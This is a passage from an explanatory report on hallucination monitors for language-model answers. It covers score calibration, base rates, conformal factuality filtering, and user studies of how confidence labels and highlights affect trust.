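| 0.8 to 1 | 80 | 0.90 | 70% | 0.20 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the share of spans in each band. Here it is 0.6 × 0.06 + 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.12 × 0.20 + 0.08 × 0.20, or about 0.12.

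A low ECE doesn't make a monitor useful. In the table, 164 of the 1,000 spans are wrong, so a monitor that gave every span a score of 0.164 would have an ECE of zero and an AUC of 0.5. ECE also gives little weight to rare high scores. The top band adds only 0.016 to the total, although its spans are the ones a product is most likely to flag. An operator should check the bands near the warning threshold as well as the overall ECE.

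### Repairing the scores

The simplest fix is to replace each score with the error rate in its band, so a score of 0.65 in the table would become 45%. A smoother method is to fit a curve to the marked answers. Temperature scaling converts a score s to z = ln(s/(1 − s)), divides z by a number T, and converts the result back with the sigmoid function. Scores move towards 0.5 when T is above 1 and away from 0.5 when T is below 1.

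For an early version of SpanUQ, the best temperature T was 0.83, which turns a score of 0.80 into 0.84. Rescaling the scores this way lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.052 to 0.029. A later version allowed for span scores that cluster near 0, near 1 and in between, and its ECE was 0.020 before any correction.

Temperature scaling leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged, so it can't repair scores that are all too high, like those for Qwen3-4B. Platt scaling can, because it uses σ(az + b), where b shifts every score in the same direction. With a = 1 and b = −1, a score of 0.5 becomes 0.27. Neither method changes the order of the scores (as long as a is positive), so the AUC stays the same.

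A calibrated score estimates only what its labels measure. SpanUQ's labels measure how often a model's other answers contradict a claim. Human annotators found that 5.8% of the spans in the lowest band of disagreement were false, compared with 87.6% in the highest. A score that correctly predicts almost no disagreement can therefore still leave about a 6% chance that the claim is false. An operator that wants to display the probability that a claim is false has to fit the calibration curve to claims that someone has fact-checked.

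### Why a repair may fail on new subjects

A curve fitted on one subject reflects that subject's base rate. In Zhang and colleagues' training data, the average disagreement label was 0.16 for biographies of well-known people and 0.48 for obscure ones. Suppose, for simplicity, that these are the true error rates, that an operator fits its curve only on well-known people, and that a span then gets a score of 30%.

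Bayes' rule tells us what the same score means for an obscure person. The odds of an error are the probability of an error divided by the probability of no error. For well-known people, the odds before seeing the score are 0.16/0.84, or 0.19, and a score of 30% raises them to 0.43, which multiplies them by 2.25. For obscure people, the odds start at 0.48/0.52, or 0.92, and multiplying by 2.25 gives 2.08, so the probability of an error is 68% even though the screen would still show 30%.

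This calculation assumes that false spans get the same spread of scores in both groups, and that correct spans do too. If the detector gives higher scores to claims about obscure people, the error will be smaller. Good ranking does not prevent this error. SpanUQ's AUC was 0.95 for well-known people and 0.94 for obscure ones, so an operator who watched only the AUC would see almost no difference between the groups.

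### Why most flags can be wrong

The base rate also determines how far a user should believe a flag. Take a monitor with a recall of 70% and a false positive rate of 10%, close to the best result of Obeso and colleagues on long answers. If π is the base rate, the share of flags that are right is

0.7π / (0.7π + 0.1(1 − π))

The table applies this to 1,000 details at three illustrative base rates.

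| Base rate | Hallucinations flagged | Correct details flagged | Share of flags that are right | Share of unflagged details that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 | 99 | 7% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 35 | 95 | 27% | 1.7% |
| 20% | 140 | 80 | 64% | 7.7% |

At a base rate of 5%, nearly three in four flags are false alarms. When a better language model hallucinates less often, the unflagged text gets safer, but a larger share of the flags are wrong, even if the monitor works as before. For half the flags to be right at a base rate of 5%, the monitor would need to cut its false positive rate to 3.7% while keeping its 70% recall.

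Measured hallucination rates depend heavily on the questions and on what the researchers count. In 2026, human annotators judged 18.6% of Qwen3-14B's spans wrong. At that rate, the monitor would be close to the bottom row, with about 62% of its flags right. Counting whole answers gives much higher rates. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) found at least one unsupported claim in roughly 70 to 75% of GPT-4's short biographies. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, Llama-3.3-70B got more than 70% of its attempted answers wrong. Bouchard and Chauhan cite an OpenAI figure of up to 37.1% for GPT-4.5 on some benchmarks.

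These models are small or several generations old, and some of the questions were chosen to be hard, so none of the figures gives the error rate for a leading model of late 2026 answering ordinary users. An operator has to measure its own model's error rate by checking a fairly large random sample of details. If 15 of 300 details are wrong, the estimate is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 2.5% to 7.5%. Across that range, the share of flags that are right rises from 15% to 36%.

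### From flagged spans to a warning on the whole answer

Some products show one warning for a whole answer, which requires a rule for combining the span scores. The simplest rule is to warn if any span's score exceeds the threshold. Suppose an answer contains 20 names and dates, all correct, and each has a 10% chance of a false flag. If these errors are independent, the chance of a false warning on the answer is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%.

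Independent errors are the worst plausible case. If false flags cluster in a few answers, fewer correct answers will get a warning, and if all 20 spans were always flagged or cleared together, 10% of correct answers would get one. With independent errors, keeping false warnings to 10% of correct answers would require a false positive rate of about 0.5% per span, and the monitor would miss many more hallucinations at that threshold.

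A count rule avoids some false warnings by requiring several flags before showing a warning. The table shows how often an answer with 20 details would get a warning, assuming that errors are independent and recall is still 70%.

| Warn if the answer has | All 20 correct | One hallucinated | Five hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least one flag | 88% | 96% | nearly 100% |
| at least two flags | 61% | 78% | 99% |
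| at least four flags | 13% | 24% | 84% |

Requiring four flags works fairly well for finding answers with many errors, but poorly for finding a single false citation in an otherwise correct legal brief.

Averaging has the same weakness. If 19 spans score 0.1 and one scores 0.9, the mean is only 0.14. An answer with 20 spans at 0.2 has a higher mean, although no span in it stands out. Ranking by the maximum score would reverse the order of the two answers.

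The best rule for combining token scores may depend on the task. Bouchard and Chauhan compared the lowest token probability, a worst-case rule like the maximum, with the geometric mean. The lowest probability had a better F1 on all four sets of factual and commonsense questions, but a worse F1 on both sets of arithmetic problems. One wrong name can make a short factual answer wrong, which may explain part of the difference.

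If the span scores are calibrated probabilities and errors are independent, multiplying the spans' chances of being correct gives the chance that the whole answer is correct. For 20 spans, each with a 5% chance of error, that is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. The answer probably contains an error, even though each span is unlikely to be wrong. Flagging spans individually avoids the need to combine scores, but a correct answer with 20 details would show two false flags on average if each detail had a 10% chance of being wrongly flagged.

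### When a check is worth its cost

A threshold should depend on what happens after a flag. Suppose that checking a detail costs c, that acting on an error costs L, and that the check finds an existing error with probability d. If the detail is wrong with probability p, the check saves p × d × L on average. It is worth doing when this exceeds c, or when

p > c / (L × d)

Suppose someone asks a chatbot when a museum closes. Checking the museum's website takes one minute and gives the right answer nine times in ten, while a wasted trip takes 20 minutes. Checking is therefore worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 1/(20 × 0.9), or 5.6%. With a base rate of 5%, a flagged detail has a 27% chance of being wrong and an unflagged one has a 1.7% chance, so the user should check the closing time only if the monitor flags it.

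Suppose a nurse asks a language model for the maximum dose of a drug. Checking the answer takes five minutes and catches 80% of errors, and the hospital treats the harm from a wrong dose as equivalent to losing 100 hours, or 6,000 minutes. Checking is then worthwhile if the chance of an error is above 5/(6,000 × 0.8), or about 0.1%. Even an unflagged dose is far more likely than that to be wrong, so the nurse should check every dose. The monitor might still help decide which one to check first.

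With these error rates, a monitor changes what a sensible user does only if the user's threshold for checking is between 1.7% and 27%. Below that range the user should check everything, and above it even a flagged detail isn't worth checking. The range depends on the base rate of errors. At a base rate of 20%, an unflagged closing time has a 7.7% chance of being wrong, which is above the museum visitor's 5.6% threshold, so the visitor should check it too.

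The formula leaves out the risk that checking will lead someone to reject a correct answer, and it works only if p is a calibrated probability. Still, it is a better starting point than maximising a general accuracy measure. Bouchard and Chauhan say that the threshold should reflect how bad misses are compared with false alarms, but in their experiments they chose thresholds by F1, with correct answers as the positive class. If nine in ten answers are correct, a monitor that never flags anything gets an F1 of 0.95.

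### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

Mohri and Hashimoto's conformal factuality method removes doubtful claims from an answer, using labeled examples to decide how many to remove. The operator chooses a target, such as 80%, and the method guarantees that at least that share of the filtered answers will contain no false claim. The scores don't have to work as probabilities, and because the guarantee covers whole answers, errors in different spans don't have to be independent.

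The method splits each answer into claims and gives each claim a confidence score, the reverse of a hallucination score. For every marked answer, it then finds the lowest threshold that would remove all the false claims. Suppose nine marked answers need thresholds of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.35, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. For a target of 80%, the method takes the eighth, 0.7, and removes any claim in a new answer that scores lower.

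This works because, if the new answer comes from the same mix as the nine marked ones, the threshold it needs is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined order. That threshold therefore has an eight in ten chance of being no higher than 0.7, in which case the filter removes every false claim. With n marked answers and an allowed error rate of α, the method takes the threshold in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The chance that the filtered answer has no false claims is then at least 1 − α and at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

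The argument depends on exchangeability, meaning that every order in which the marked answers and the new one could have arrived was equally likely. A change in the users, topics or language model can break this assumption. The guarantee is also an average over all answers, so it can hold overall while failing for a particular subject.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 questions from each of three collections. They labeled the claims themselves because they had found many errors in earlier crowd-sourced labels. To score a claim, they generated five more answers and counted how many contained it. The filter raised the share of biographies with no false claim to about 80% and kept around half of the claims. In one biography of a Canadian journalist, it removed his birth date and a supposed series of award nominations but kept his newspaper career. On ordinary search questions,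 removing about a quarter of the claims raised the share of fully correct answers by about 15 percentage points.

The tests set each threshold on a random half of a collection, which contained only 25 answers. The share of correct answers varied between splits with a standard deviation of about 9 points. Some of this variation is noise from the equally small test halves, but an operator that calibrates once on a small sample shouldn't expect to hit its target exactly.

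The method also evaluates each claim separately, as *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) explains. This works better for a biography than for a proof, where removing one step can leave the next without support.

### How much text survives

A filter can meet any target for false claims by deleting enough text, since an empty answer contains none. In *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much medical text three methods kept. All three met their overall targets.

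| Target | Mohri and Hashimoto's method | Method of Cherian and colleagues | Noh and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6% of claims kept | 56% | 71% |
| 90% | 2% | 31% | 50% |
| 95% | 1% | 18% | 30% |

Noh and colleagues rank the claims by confidence and multiply their scores in order, starting with the highest. If four claims have scores of 0.99, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.6, the running products are 0.99, 0.94, 0.85 and 0.51, and a threshold of 0.8 keeps the first three. They again use marked answers to set the threshold. In Mohri and Hashimoto's method, the threshold depends on the highest-scoring false claim in each marked answer, so one badly scored claim can force a strict threshold. The running product also takes the other claims' scores into account. Part of the improvement probably also comes from the scores, which combine the judgements of three large language models.

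The method in the middle column comes from *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024), which adapts the threshold to the kind of question. In the paper's biography tests, Mohri and Hashimoto's single threshold gave error rates that varied with how often people viewed the subject's Wikipedia page. The adapted threshold kept the error rate steady by removing more claims about obscure people and fewer about famous ones. Cherian and colleagues counted a biography as acceptable if it had up to three false claims, because with such weak scores a strict rule would have left little text.

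The promised probability that an answer contains no unsupported claims can also vary by question. For a question about the shingles vaccine, a 90% target removed nearly the whole answer, while a 63% target kept almost all of it. Across the medical questions, the promised probabilities ranged from 50% to 85% and closely matched the observed rates. A patient might prefer an answer with an accurate 63% target to almost no answer, but that answer still has a 37% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim. The labels also limit the result, because GPT-3.5 judged the claims against reference answers, most of which a language model had written.

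### When the questions change

Later tests show how much the method depends on exchangeability. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied it to models that answered from supplied reference text in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* When they set the threshold with claims written by GPT-4 and then filtered another model's answers, the share of fully factual answers could fall below the target, most clearly in mathematics. Some scoring methods stayed reliable with one model but behaved differently with others.

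In a test that replaced between a tenth and half of the true claims with plausible false ones, the share of fully factual answers dropped sharply. Adding enough false claims of the same kind to the calibration data brought the share back up to the target, but made the threshold so strict that many more answers came out empty. In practice, an operator wouldn't know in advance how many such claims to expect.

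Difficulty alone can cause the same failure. Noh and colleagues set their thresholds on easier medical questions, aiming for 80% of answers to be fully correct, and tested them on harder ones. Across three groups of answers, divided by how prone they were to false claims, only 65% to 77% were fully correct. Resampling the calibration questions to resemble the harder ones, using features such as prompt and answer length, raised the worst group from 65% to 84%, but the other two reached only 75% and 76%.

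## Ways of showing the score to users

An operator can show users the whole answer with its scores instead of filtering out doubtful claims. Do, Dugan and colleagues (2024) wrote a good test case in *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions*, an answer to the question of which films Beyoncé starred in and with whom. According to the answer, she was in the musical comedy *The Fighting Temptations* in 2002 with Missy Elliott, and in the documentary *Austin Powers in Goldmember* in 2003 with Foxxy Cleopatra.

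The film titles are right, but the years are swapped and *Goldmember* is a comedy. Beyoncé's co-stars were Cuba Gooding Jr. and Mike Myers. Elliott performed on a single from the soundtrack, and Foxxy Cleopatra is the character Beyoncé played. Suppose a monitor gives the details these hallucination scores.

| Detail | Score | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| musical comedy | 0.1 | yes |
| *The Fighting Temptations* | 0.1 | yes |
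| in 2002 | 0.8 | no |
| with Missy Elliott | 0.7 | no |
| documentary | 0.5 | no |
| *Austin Powers in Goldmember* | 0.1 | yes |
| in 2003 | 0.8 | no |
| with Foxxy Cleopatra | 0.9 | no |

### Six displays for the same answer

A single percentage, or a label such as "high risk", helps the user decide whether to check the answer, but not where to start. The figure also depends on a rule for combining the scores that the user doesn't see. For the same text, a screen could show the average of these scores (50%), the highest (90%), or the chance that the answer contains at least one error (over 99.9% if the errors are independent). *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025), which extended the Beyoncé study, left out whole-answer scores because people in earlier research had found them hard to interpret and little help in locating errors.

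Highlighting doubtful passages lets the user go straight to them. At a threshold of 0.6, the product would shade both years and both co-stars. It would leave "Documentary" unshaded, like the film titles, although its score gives it an even chance of being wrong. The user also can't see that Foxxy Cleopatra scored higher than Missy Elliott.

Colouring every passage solves both problems. On a scale from green to red, "documentary" gets a shade in the middle, and a user with time for only one search would start with Foxxy Cleopatra. But a long answer becomes a patchwork of colours, and some users may take green as proof that a passage is true. Red and green are also a poor choice for colour-blind readers, as Do and colleagues acknowledge.

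A number beside each phrase lets users apply their own threshold to each detail, such as the 5.6% at which the museum visitor should check a closing time. But it clutters the text the most of all the displays, and "80%" looks like a probability even if nobody has calibrated the score.

Any of these displays can offer details on request. Tapping "2002" might open a panel with the Wikipedia sentence that dates the film to 2003. The panel gives users evidence to judge, though users in a hurry won't open it. It also requires a monitor that has a source to show, which a probe that reads activations does not.

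Finally, the wording can express the doubt, as in "*The Fighting Temptations*, possibly in 2002". A hedge remains when the text is copied into an e-mail, and it works in a voice assistant, which can't show a highlight. But "possibly" could mean 20% or 80%, and the reader can't tell whether it reflects a detector's score or just the model's style.

### Comparing colours, highlights and numbers

Do and colleagues compared several of these displays in two experiments, each with 104 IBM employees. The Beyoncé experiment appears in both papers. Participants saw the question, the answer and a source text, which the researchers told them to treat as accurate. They rated the plain answer first and then six marked versions, which applied three designs to either whole phrases or single terms. One design coloured everything, another highlighted only the parts with low factuality, and the third added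 a number and a coloured underline. In the phrase versions, one wrong word lowered the score of the whole phrase.

The later experiment used a medical question and a human resources (HR) question. In both experiments the markings were unusually good. The researchers scored the Beyoncé answer by hand. For the other questions, software compared a doctored answer with a correct one. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

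| Display | Trust, Beyoncé | Trust, medical/HR | Ease of checking, Beyoncé | Ease of checking, medical/HR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No markings | 2.63 | 2.75 | 4.29 | 4.81 |
| Phrases, colour on all | 3.31 | 3.67 | 4.74 | 5.03 |
| Phrases, low scores only | 3.22 | 3.38 | 4.53 | 4.58 |
| Phrases, numbers | 3.21 | 3.55 | 4.38 | 4.51 |
| Terms, colour on all | 3.62 | 3.34 | 4.72 | 4.23 |
| Terms, low scores only | 3.49 | 3.18 | 4.88 | 4.44 |
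| Terms, numbers | 3.54 | 2.94 | 4.32 | 3.57 |

Every display raised trust significantly except numbers on single terms in the medical/HR experiment. The effect on ease of checking is less clear. Colour on every phrase did best overall, but its advantage over plain text was significant only in the Beyoncé experiment. Colour on every term made checking seem easier in the Beyoncé experiment but harder in the medical/HR one. The number of marks may explain this difference, since the Beyoncé answer had 10 marked terms, while the medical answer had 17 and the HR answer had 39.

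Shading every token that a probe scores would produce even more marks, so an operator would do better to group the tokens into phrases first.

Participants also preferred marking phrases (53%) to marking single terms (27%) after the Beyoncé experiment. When people in the medical/HR experiment ranked all seven versions, colour on every phrase came first, with an average rank of 2.6. Numbers on single terms ranked as low as no markings. Do and colleagues suggest that colours may suit an imperfect detector better than exact numbers, because one colour covers a range of scores.

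Users do not always like highlights. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared several ways of helping people decide when to follow a model's advice. Participants rated only one of these, highlighting uncertain text, below the unmarked control in every category. The researchers suspected that their version had made people too uncertain. Do and colleagues' participants judged accurate markings on a single answer and had no decision to make, which may have produced more favourable ratings.

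In the Beyoncé experiment, 17 people had rated the plain answer's accuracy at 5 or more, although about half of it was wrong. Their trust fell after they saw the scores, while average trust among the other 87 rose. The same split appeared in the medical/HR experiment, where 13 people had initially given a high rating. Do and colleagues interpret this as calibration. They suggest that people who had missed the errors now saw them, and people who had spotted the errors saw that the system had flagged them too.

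That is plausible, but people who give an unusually high rating tend to give a more ordinary one the next time regardless. Everyone saw the plain version first, and no group rated it twice, so the experiments can't separate this tendency from the effect of the scores. The researchers also didn't count how many errors people found, so "ease of checking" reflects only participants' impressions.

The 2024 paper also tested two ways of linking the Beyoncé answer to its source. Numbered references raised trust from 2.63 to 3.40, and highlighting the relevant source passages raised it to 3.23. Both also lowered ease of checking from 4.29 to 3.81, a drawback that an operator measuring only trust would have missed. Participants commented that the marks overwhelmed and distracted them.

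### HILL, an early working prototype

Do and colleagues used pictures of an interface, while Leiser, Knaeble and colleagues (2024), in *HILL*, built a working one on top of ChatGPT. They started with clickable mock-ups, which nine people aged 22 to 59 tried while thinking aloud. Participants then saw the features in small groups and chose the best and worst from each. A feature gained a point for each "best" vote and lost one for each "worst" vote.

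A numerical confidence score got 7 points and a coloured high/medium/low label got 6, but the same label without colour got −21. Colouring uncertain passages got 14. Hedged wording got −17, the lowest in its group. Five participants complained that the product didn't clearly mark the hedges, and two overlooked them. Participants also wanted to know what the confidence score was based on.

In the finished prototype, the answer was a complicated sum. After GPT-3.5 had written a reply, HILL sent it four more requests. They asked for sources, for signs of political slant or paid content, for errors and subjective statements, and for a rating of the reply's accuracy. HILL converted the results to a scale from 0 to 1 and combined them:

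confidence = 0.5 × self-rating + 0.3 × passages score + 0.1 × sources score + 0.05 × political score + 0.05 × commercial score

The passages score starts at 1 and loses 0.25 for each passage flagged as a possible hallucination. The sources score is 0.5 for one working link and rises by 0.1 for each further link. Suppose GPT-3.5 rates its reply at 0.9 and flags two passages, HILL finds one working link, and the political and commercial scores are both 1. The confidence score is then 0.45 + 0.15 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05, or 75%. A second link would raise it to 76%, even if the linked page was unrelated to the answer, because HILL only tested whether the address worked.

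Leiser and colleagues tried the prototype on 128 questions, half of which had no answer in the accompanying text. HILL flagged something in 24 of the 38 wrong replies (63%) and in 28 of the 90 correct ones (31%), so more than half of its warnings were false alarms. The confidence score did worse, averaging 83.8 for correct replies and 82.4 for wrong ones. The display that people had preferred for showing confidence therefore gave them almost no information about whether a reply was correct. A current model would probably do better than GPT-3.5, but a popular design can still display a useless score, and testing only the interface won't reveal that problem.

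Seventeen people then compared HILL with ordinary ChatGPT in a survey. On a seven-point scale, they rated HILL 6.71 on average for drawing attention to possible hallucinations, and ChatGPT 3.65. They were also less critical of statements that HILL presented as facts (3.76 against 5.12 for ChatGPT). Leiser and colleagues recognise that this is dangerous, because HILL had flagged nothing in 14 of the 38 wrong replies, and less critical users would be more likely to believe those replies.

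### What "85% confident" means to a reader

Warren and colleagues interviewed eight Americans in March 2025, and the question of what a score is based on came up again. Each hour-long interview included mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question about a medicine's side effects. One version showed "85%" for high confidence and "30%" for low. All the participants wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, but they understood the number in different ways.

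| Reading of "85% confident" | What the user might conclude |
|---|---|
| The chance that the answer is right | About 15 in 100 such answers are wrong |
| The share of the answer that is right | About one detail in seven is wrong |
| How closely the answer follows its source | The answer is about as reliable as the source |
| Proof that the system has checked | There is no need to check again |

Several people switched between interpretations during the same interview. The last interpretation is the most dangerous. One participant took high confidence to mean "you double-checked, you verified", and saw no need to repeat the work.

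Most participants preferred percentages to labels because numbers seemed more exact, though some found a percentage vague without an explanation of how the system had calculated it. For simple questions, a high or low label was often enough. One participant independently suggested bolding doubtful passages and asking the reader to check them. The participants were eight regular AI users aged 16 to 29, so the interviews show that the misreadings occur but not how common they are.

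A label can prevent most of these misreadings. For the date in the Beyoncé answer, it might read: "About 8 in 10 dates with this score are wrong. We have not looked this one up." Because the label refers to one date, users should not mistake the figure for the share of the answer that is wrong. The second sentence makes clear that the system has not checked the date. If the monitor does compare the answer with a document, the label should name the document, since the answer may repeat the document's mistakes.

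If the score isn't calibrated, a label such as "worth checking" is less misleading than a percentage. The label should also make clear whether a high score is good or bad. A score of 90 is reassuring in HILL, where it measures confidence, but a strong warning in Fujitsu's product, where the score rises with the risk of falsehood.

### When unmarked text looks verified

Even a clear warning can mislead people about the text around it. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) studied this problem with news headlines in *The Implied Truth Effect*. When fact-checkers tag some false headlines, readers may assume the untagged ones have passed a check.

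When fact-checkers tag only some false headlines, readers can reasonably infer that an untagged headline is more likely to be true. Suppose half of all headlines are false and fact-checkers tag 40% of the false ones. Of 100 headlines, 50 true and 30 false ones remain untagged, so an untagged headline has a 62.5% chance of being true, up from 50%. If the checkers also tag 40% of the true headlines as "TRUE", 30 true and 30 false ones remain untagged, and the chance returns to 50%. Pennycook and colleagues derived the same pattern from a more general model.

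They then tested it on 5,271 Americans, who rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. For some participants, half of the false headlines carried a "disputed" tag. These people rated tagged headlines as somewhat less accurate than a control group did, and untagged headlines, both true and false, as somewhat more accurate. In a second study, 1,568 people said which headlines they would consider sharing, and "FALSE" tags produced the same pattern. Adding "TRUE" tags to some of the true headlines eliminated the effect on untagged ones and even reversed it slightly.

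Readers should trust text that a hallucination monitor leaves unflagged slightly more, but only the details it has scored. If the monitor checks only for invented names and dates, the absence of a flag on a phrase like "due to opposition from" is no evidence that the explanation is right. Readers can't tell which unflagged text passed and which the monitor never examined.

A note explaining the labels may not prevent the implied truth effect. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reviews research on labels and reports that the effect persists even after researchers explain the labelling policy to participants.

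Evidence from chatbots is more limited. The HILL survey suggests the same, but its participants also saw sources and confidence scores, which could have reassured them. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), 120 people used a GPT-3 search tool to choose between cars. On a question that the tool tended to get wrong, 26% chose correctly with no marks, 53% when only low-confidence figures were marked in red, and 58% when high-confidence figures were also marked in green. With about 40 people per group, the difference between 53% and 58% could easily be due to chance. The tool's errors were usually marked in red, so the experiment can't show what happens when a monitor misses one.

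Headlines are also separate items from different publishers, whereas a chatbot's answer comes from one model, so one date marked red might make a reader doubt the whole answer instead of trusting the rest. An operator could test this by planting an unmarked error in an answer with flags elsewhere and comparing how many people catch it with and without those flags.

One remedy, suggested by the "TRUE" tags, is to mark text that has passed a check differently from unchecked text. But an error the monitor misses may then get a reassuring mark. At 70% recall, this would happen to 30% of the errors the monitor scores.

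*HoT* (2025) raises a similar concern that a method for highlighting the facts supporting an answer may persuade people to accept wrong answers. As a possible fix, a second model rated each highlight so that the display could fade the weaker ones. It gave low ratings to 13.8% of the highlights in wrong answers and 6.0% of those in correct answers. But 73% of the highlights in wrong answers still got the top rating, so most would have stayed at full strength.

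Mistaken warnings also do harm. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels on AI-generated images, cites work by Hameleers and Marquart in which maliciously assigned misinformation labels made authentic content less credible. Wrongly flagging a correct date in a model's answer could also make it less credible.

### What consumer chatbots show in late 2026

Google used to offer a button under Gemini's answers that compared their statements with search results. In 2024, Google's *Double-check responses from Gemini Apps* described how the button highlighted text. Green meant that Google Search had found similar content, and orange meant that it had found different content or nothing relevant. Text had no highlight if there wasn't enough information to evaluate it or if it wasn't meant to be factual.

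Gemini checked statements against the web only when users asked, and it gave no probabilities. Its colours could also be confusing. A date marked orange might contradict a reliable website or be too obscure to find. A statement marked green came with a link, but not necessarily to a page that Gemini had used. A pop-up explained the colours, according to Microsoft's *Google Gemini*, an example of how to communicate an AI system's limits.

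Google appears to have withdrawn the feature. Its safety site still advertised it in May 2025, and a regional Google help index still listed it in May 2026. By October 2026, the help page was titled *View related sources from Gemini Apps* and did not mention the button or the colours. It describes links within or below an answer that open in a side panel, though some answers have none. Google's *Release Notes* (2026) announce no removal between late September 2025 and July 2026, so the date and reason are unclear.

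Gemini users still get a general warning. Google's *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* says that Gemini can present inaccurate information as fact, and asks users to double-check what it writes about people. Google's recent changes to its AI search features also focus on sources. Android Authority reported in 2026 that AI Mode and AI Overviews were getting more links, previews of linked sites and quotes from online discussions.

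The evidence for ChatGPT and Claude is less direct. In October 2026, Warren and colleagues described citations and links as a common design in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and named no consumer chatbot that displays a confidence score. Business customers can get scores like those in Fujitsu's and Unique's products, while the big consumer chatbots mostly provide links that users have to check themselves.

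## What the score does to trust and acceptance

Warren and colleagues found that adding a score to a chatbot's links barely changed trust and had no detectable effect on people's willingness to use the chatbot. They tested several such displays in June 2025 on 5,151 US adults who used AI at least once a month, and their results came out in October 2026.

### One screenshot, six displays

Each participant studied one smartphone screenshot for at least 30 seconds. It showed a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug. Some answers were right and others were badly wrong. One wrong answer gave the starting dose of labetalol as 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg.

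The screenshots came in six versions. One had no indicator and another had only source icons. The other four showed high or low confidence through a text label, a more prominent chat bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), or source icons with a confident or doubtful sentence. Participants rated the answer's accuracy and their trust in the chatbot's responses from 1 to 5. The next screen showed whether the answer was right. They then rated their trust again and said how likely they were to use the chatbot and to recommend it.

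Before the reveal, people could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. On average, they rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 and of wrong ones at 3.63. The confidence indicators, which the researchers had assigned at random, affected ratings about as much as correctness did. Answers marked as high confidence averaged 3.77, and those marked as low confidence averaged 3.62.

Differences between the types of display were even smaller. The text label got the highest trust ratings and the percentage the lowest, about 0.13 standard deviations apart. Trust ratings with each indicator did not differ significantly from ratings with no indicator. After the reveal, the differences between displays disappeared, and right answers got far higher trust ratings than wrong ones, by 1.9 standard deviations.

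Acceptance also depended on whether the answer was right. Willingness to use the chatbot averaged 3.58 after a right answer and 1.76 after a wrong one, and willingness to recommend it averaged 3.32 and 1.60. The type of display made no significant difference to either. However, the researchers asked about acceptance only after telling participants whether the answer was right. In ordinary use nobody tells users this, so the experiment can't rule out that a reassuring label would keep them coming back until they notice the errors.

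Trust fell most when an answer marked as high confidence proved wrong. Among people who saw a confidence indicator, trust fell by 1.42 points when the answer proved wrong and rose by 0.45 when it proved right. Averaged over right and wrong answers, it fell by 0.57 with a high-confidence indicator and by 0.41 with a low-confidence one. Warren and colleagues therefore recommend cautious indicators.

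The extra loss is small, though, and part of it may occur because people who have just read "high confidence" start with more trust to lose. The researchers' interviews had suggested a much stronger reaction. One person said "I would probably not use AI again" when imagining a confident error.

### A random label is not a monitor

The confidence indicators were unrelated to correctness, so their AUC as a detector was 0.5. The experiment therefore shows how people react to the words "high confidence", and a monitor that is usually right could have a different effect.

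In the accuracy ratings, the indicator's effect did not depend on whether the answer was right, so adding the two effects gives a rough estimate of how much a monitor could widen the gap between ratings of right and wrong answers. Without a useful indicator, right answers scored about 0.15 points higher than wrong ones. A perfect monitor would mark every right answer as high confidence and every wrong one as low, which would add another 0.15 and double the gap to 0.30. A monitor with 72% recall and a 10% false positive rate, close to the best result of Obeso and colleagues, would add 0.15 × (0.72 − 0.10), or 0.09, for a gap of about 0.25, which is still small on a five-point scale.

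The estimate applies only to people who are seeing the indicator for the first time, in a single screenshot, with no reason to believe it and nothing at stake. Warren and colleagues acknowledge that the effects may have been weaker because participants had no decision to make.

They also suggest that confidence indicators worked less well for medical questions, which would be a problem because health is where most people in their survey wanted them. The evidence for this is thin. Medical answers got lower ratings overall, but the effect of high or low confidence on perceived accuracy did not differ significantly between topics. Both medical answers also ended with advice to consult a professional, so even the "high confidence" versions contained a caution.

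### Highlights and links in AI search

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) found clearer effects when they marked parts of an answer. In March and April 2024, they showed 4,927 US adults nine answers from Google's AI Overviews, on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. One group saw plain answers, while others saw the same text with source links, coloured highlights or other additions.

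Participants rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed that each response was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy. The researchers reversed the score for bias and averaged the five ratings to measure trust. They asked separately whether participants would share the response with an interested friend.

Li and Aral added the green and orange highlights by hand, without a monitor, and gave them the same meanings as in Gemini's old double-check feature. Green marked statements with valid references, and orange marked claims for which they had found conflicting evidence online. Each person in the highlighting group saw some answers with both colours and some with orange alone.

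| Comparison | Trust | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| Highlights, compared with a plain AI answer | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| Source links, compared with a plain AI answer | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| Orange alone, compared with orange and green | −0.34 | −0.49 |
| One bad link, compared with all links valid | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

Li and Aral's figures suggest that the loss of trust and willingness to share came almost entirely from highlighting doubts in orange without any reassurance in green, although they conclude that highlighting lowered both even when green was present. Highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 on average, and the two versions differed by 0.34. If half of the highlighted answers had both colours, the average is midway between the versions, so orange alone lowered trust by about 0.33, while orange and green together left it almost unchanged, at +0.01.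 The same calculation for sharing gives −0.42 and +0.07. Participants saw both versions, which may have exaggerated the contrast between them.

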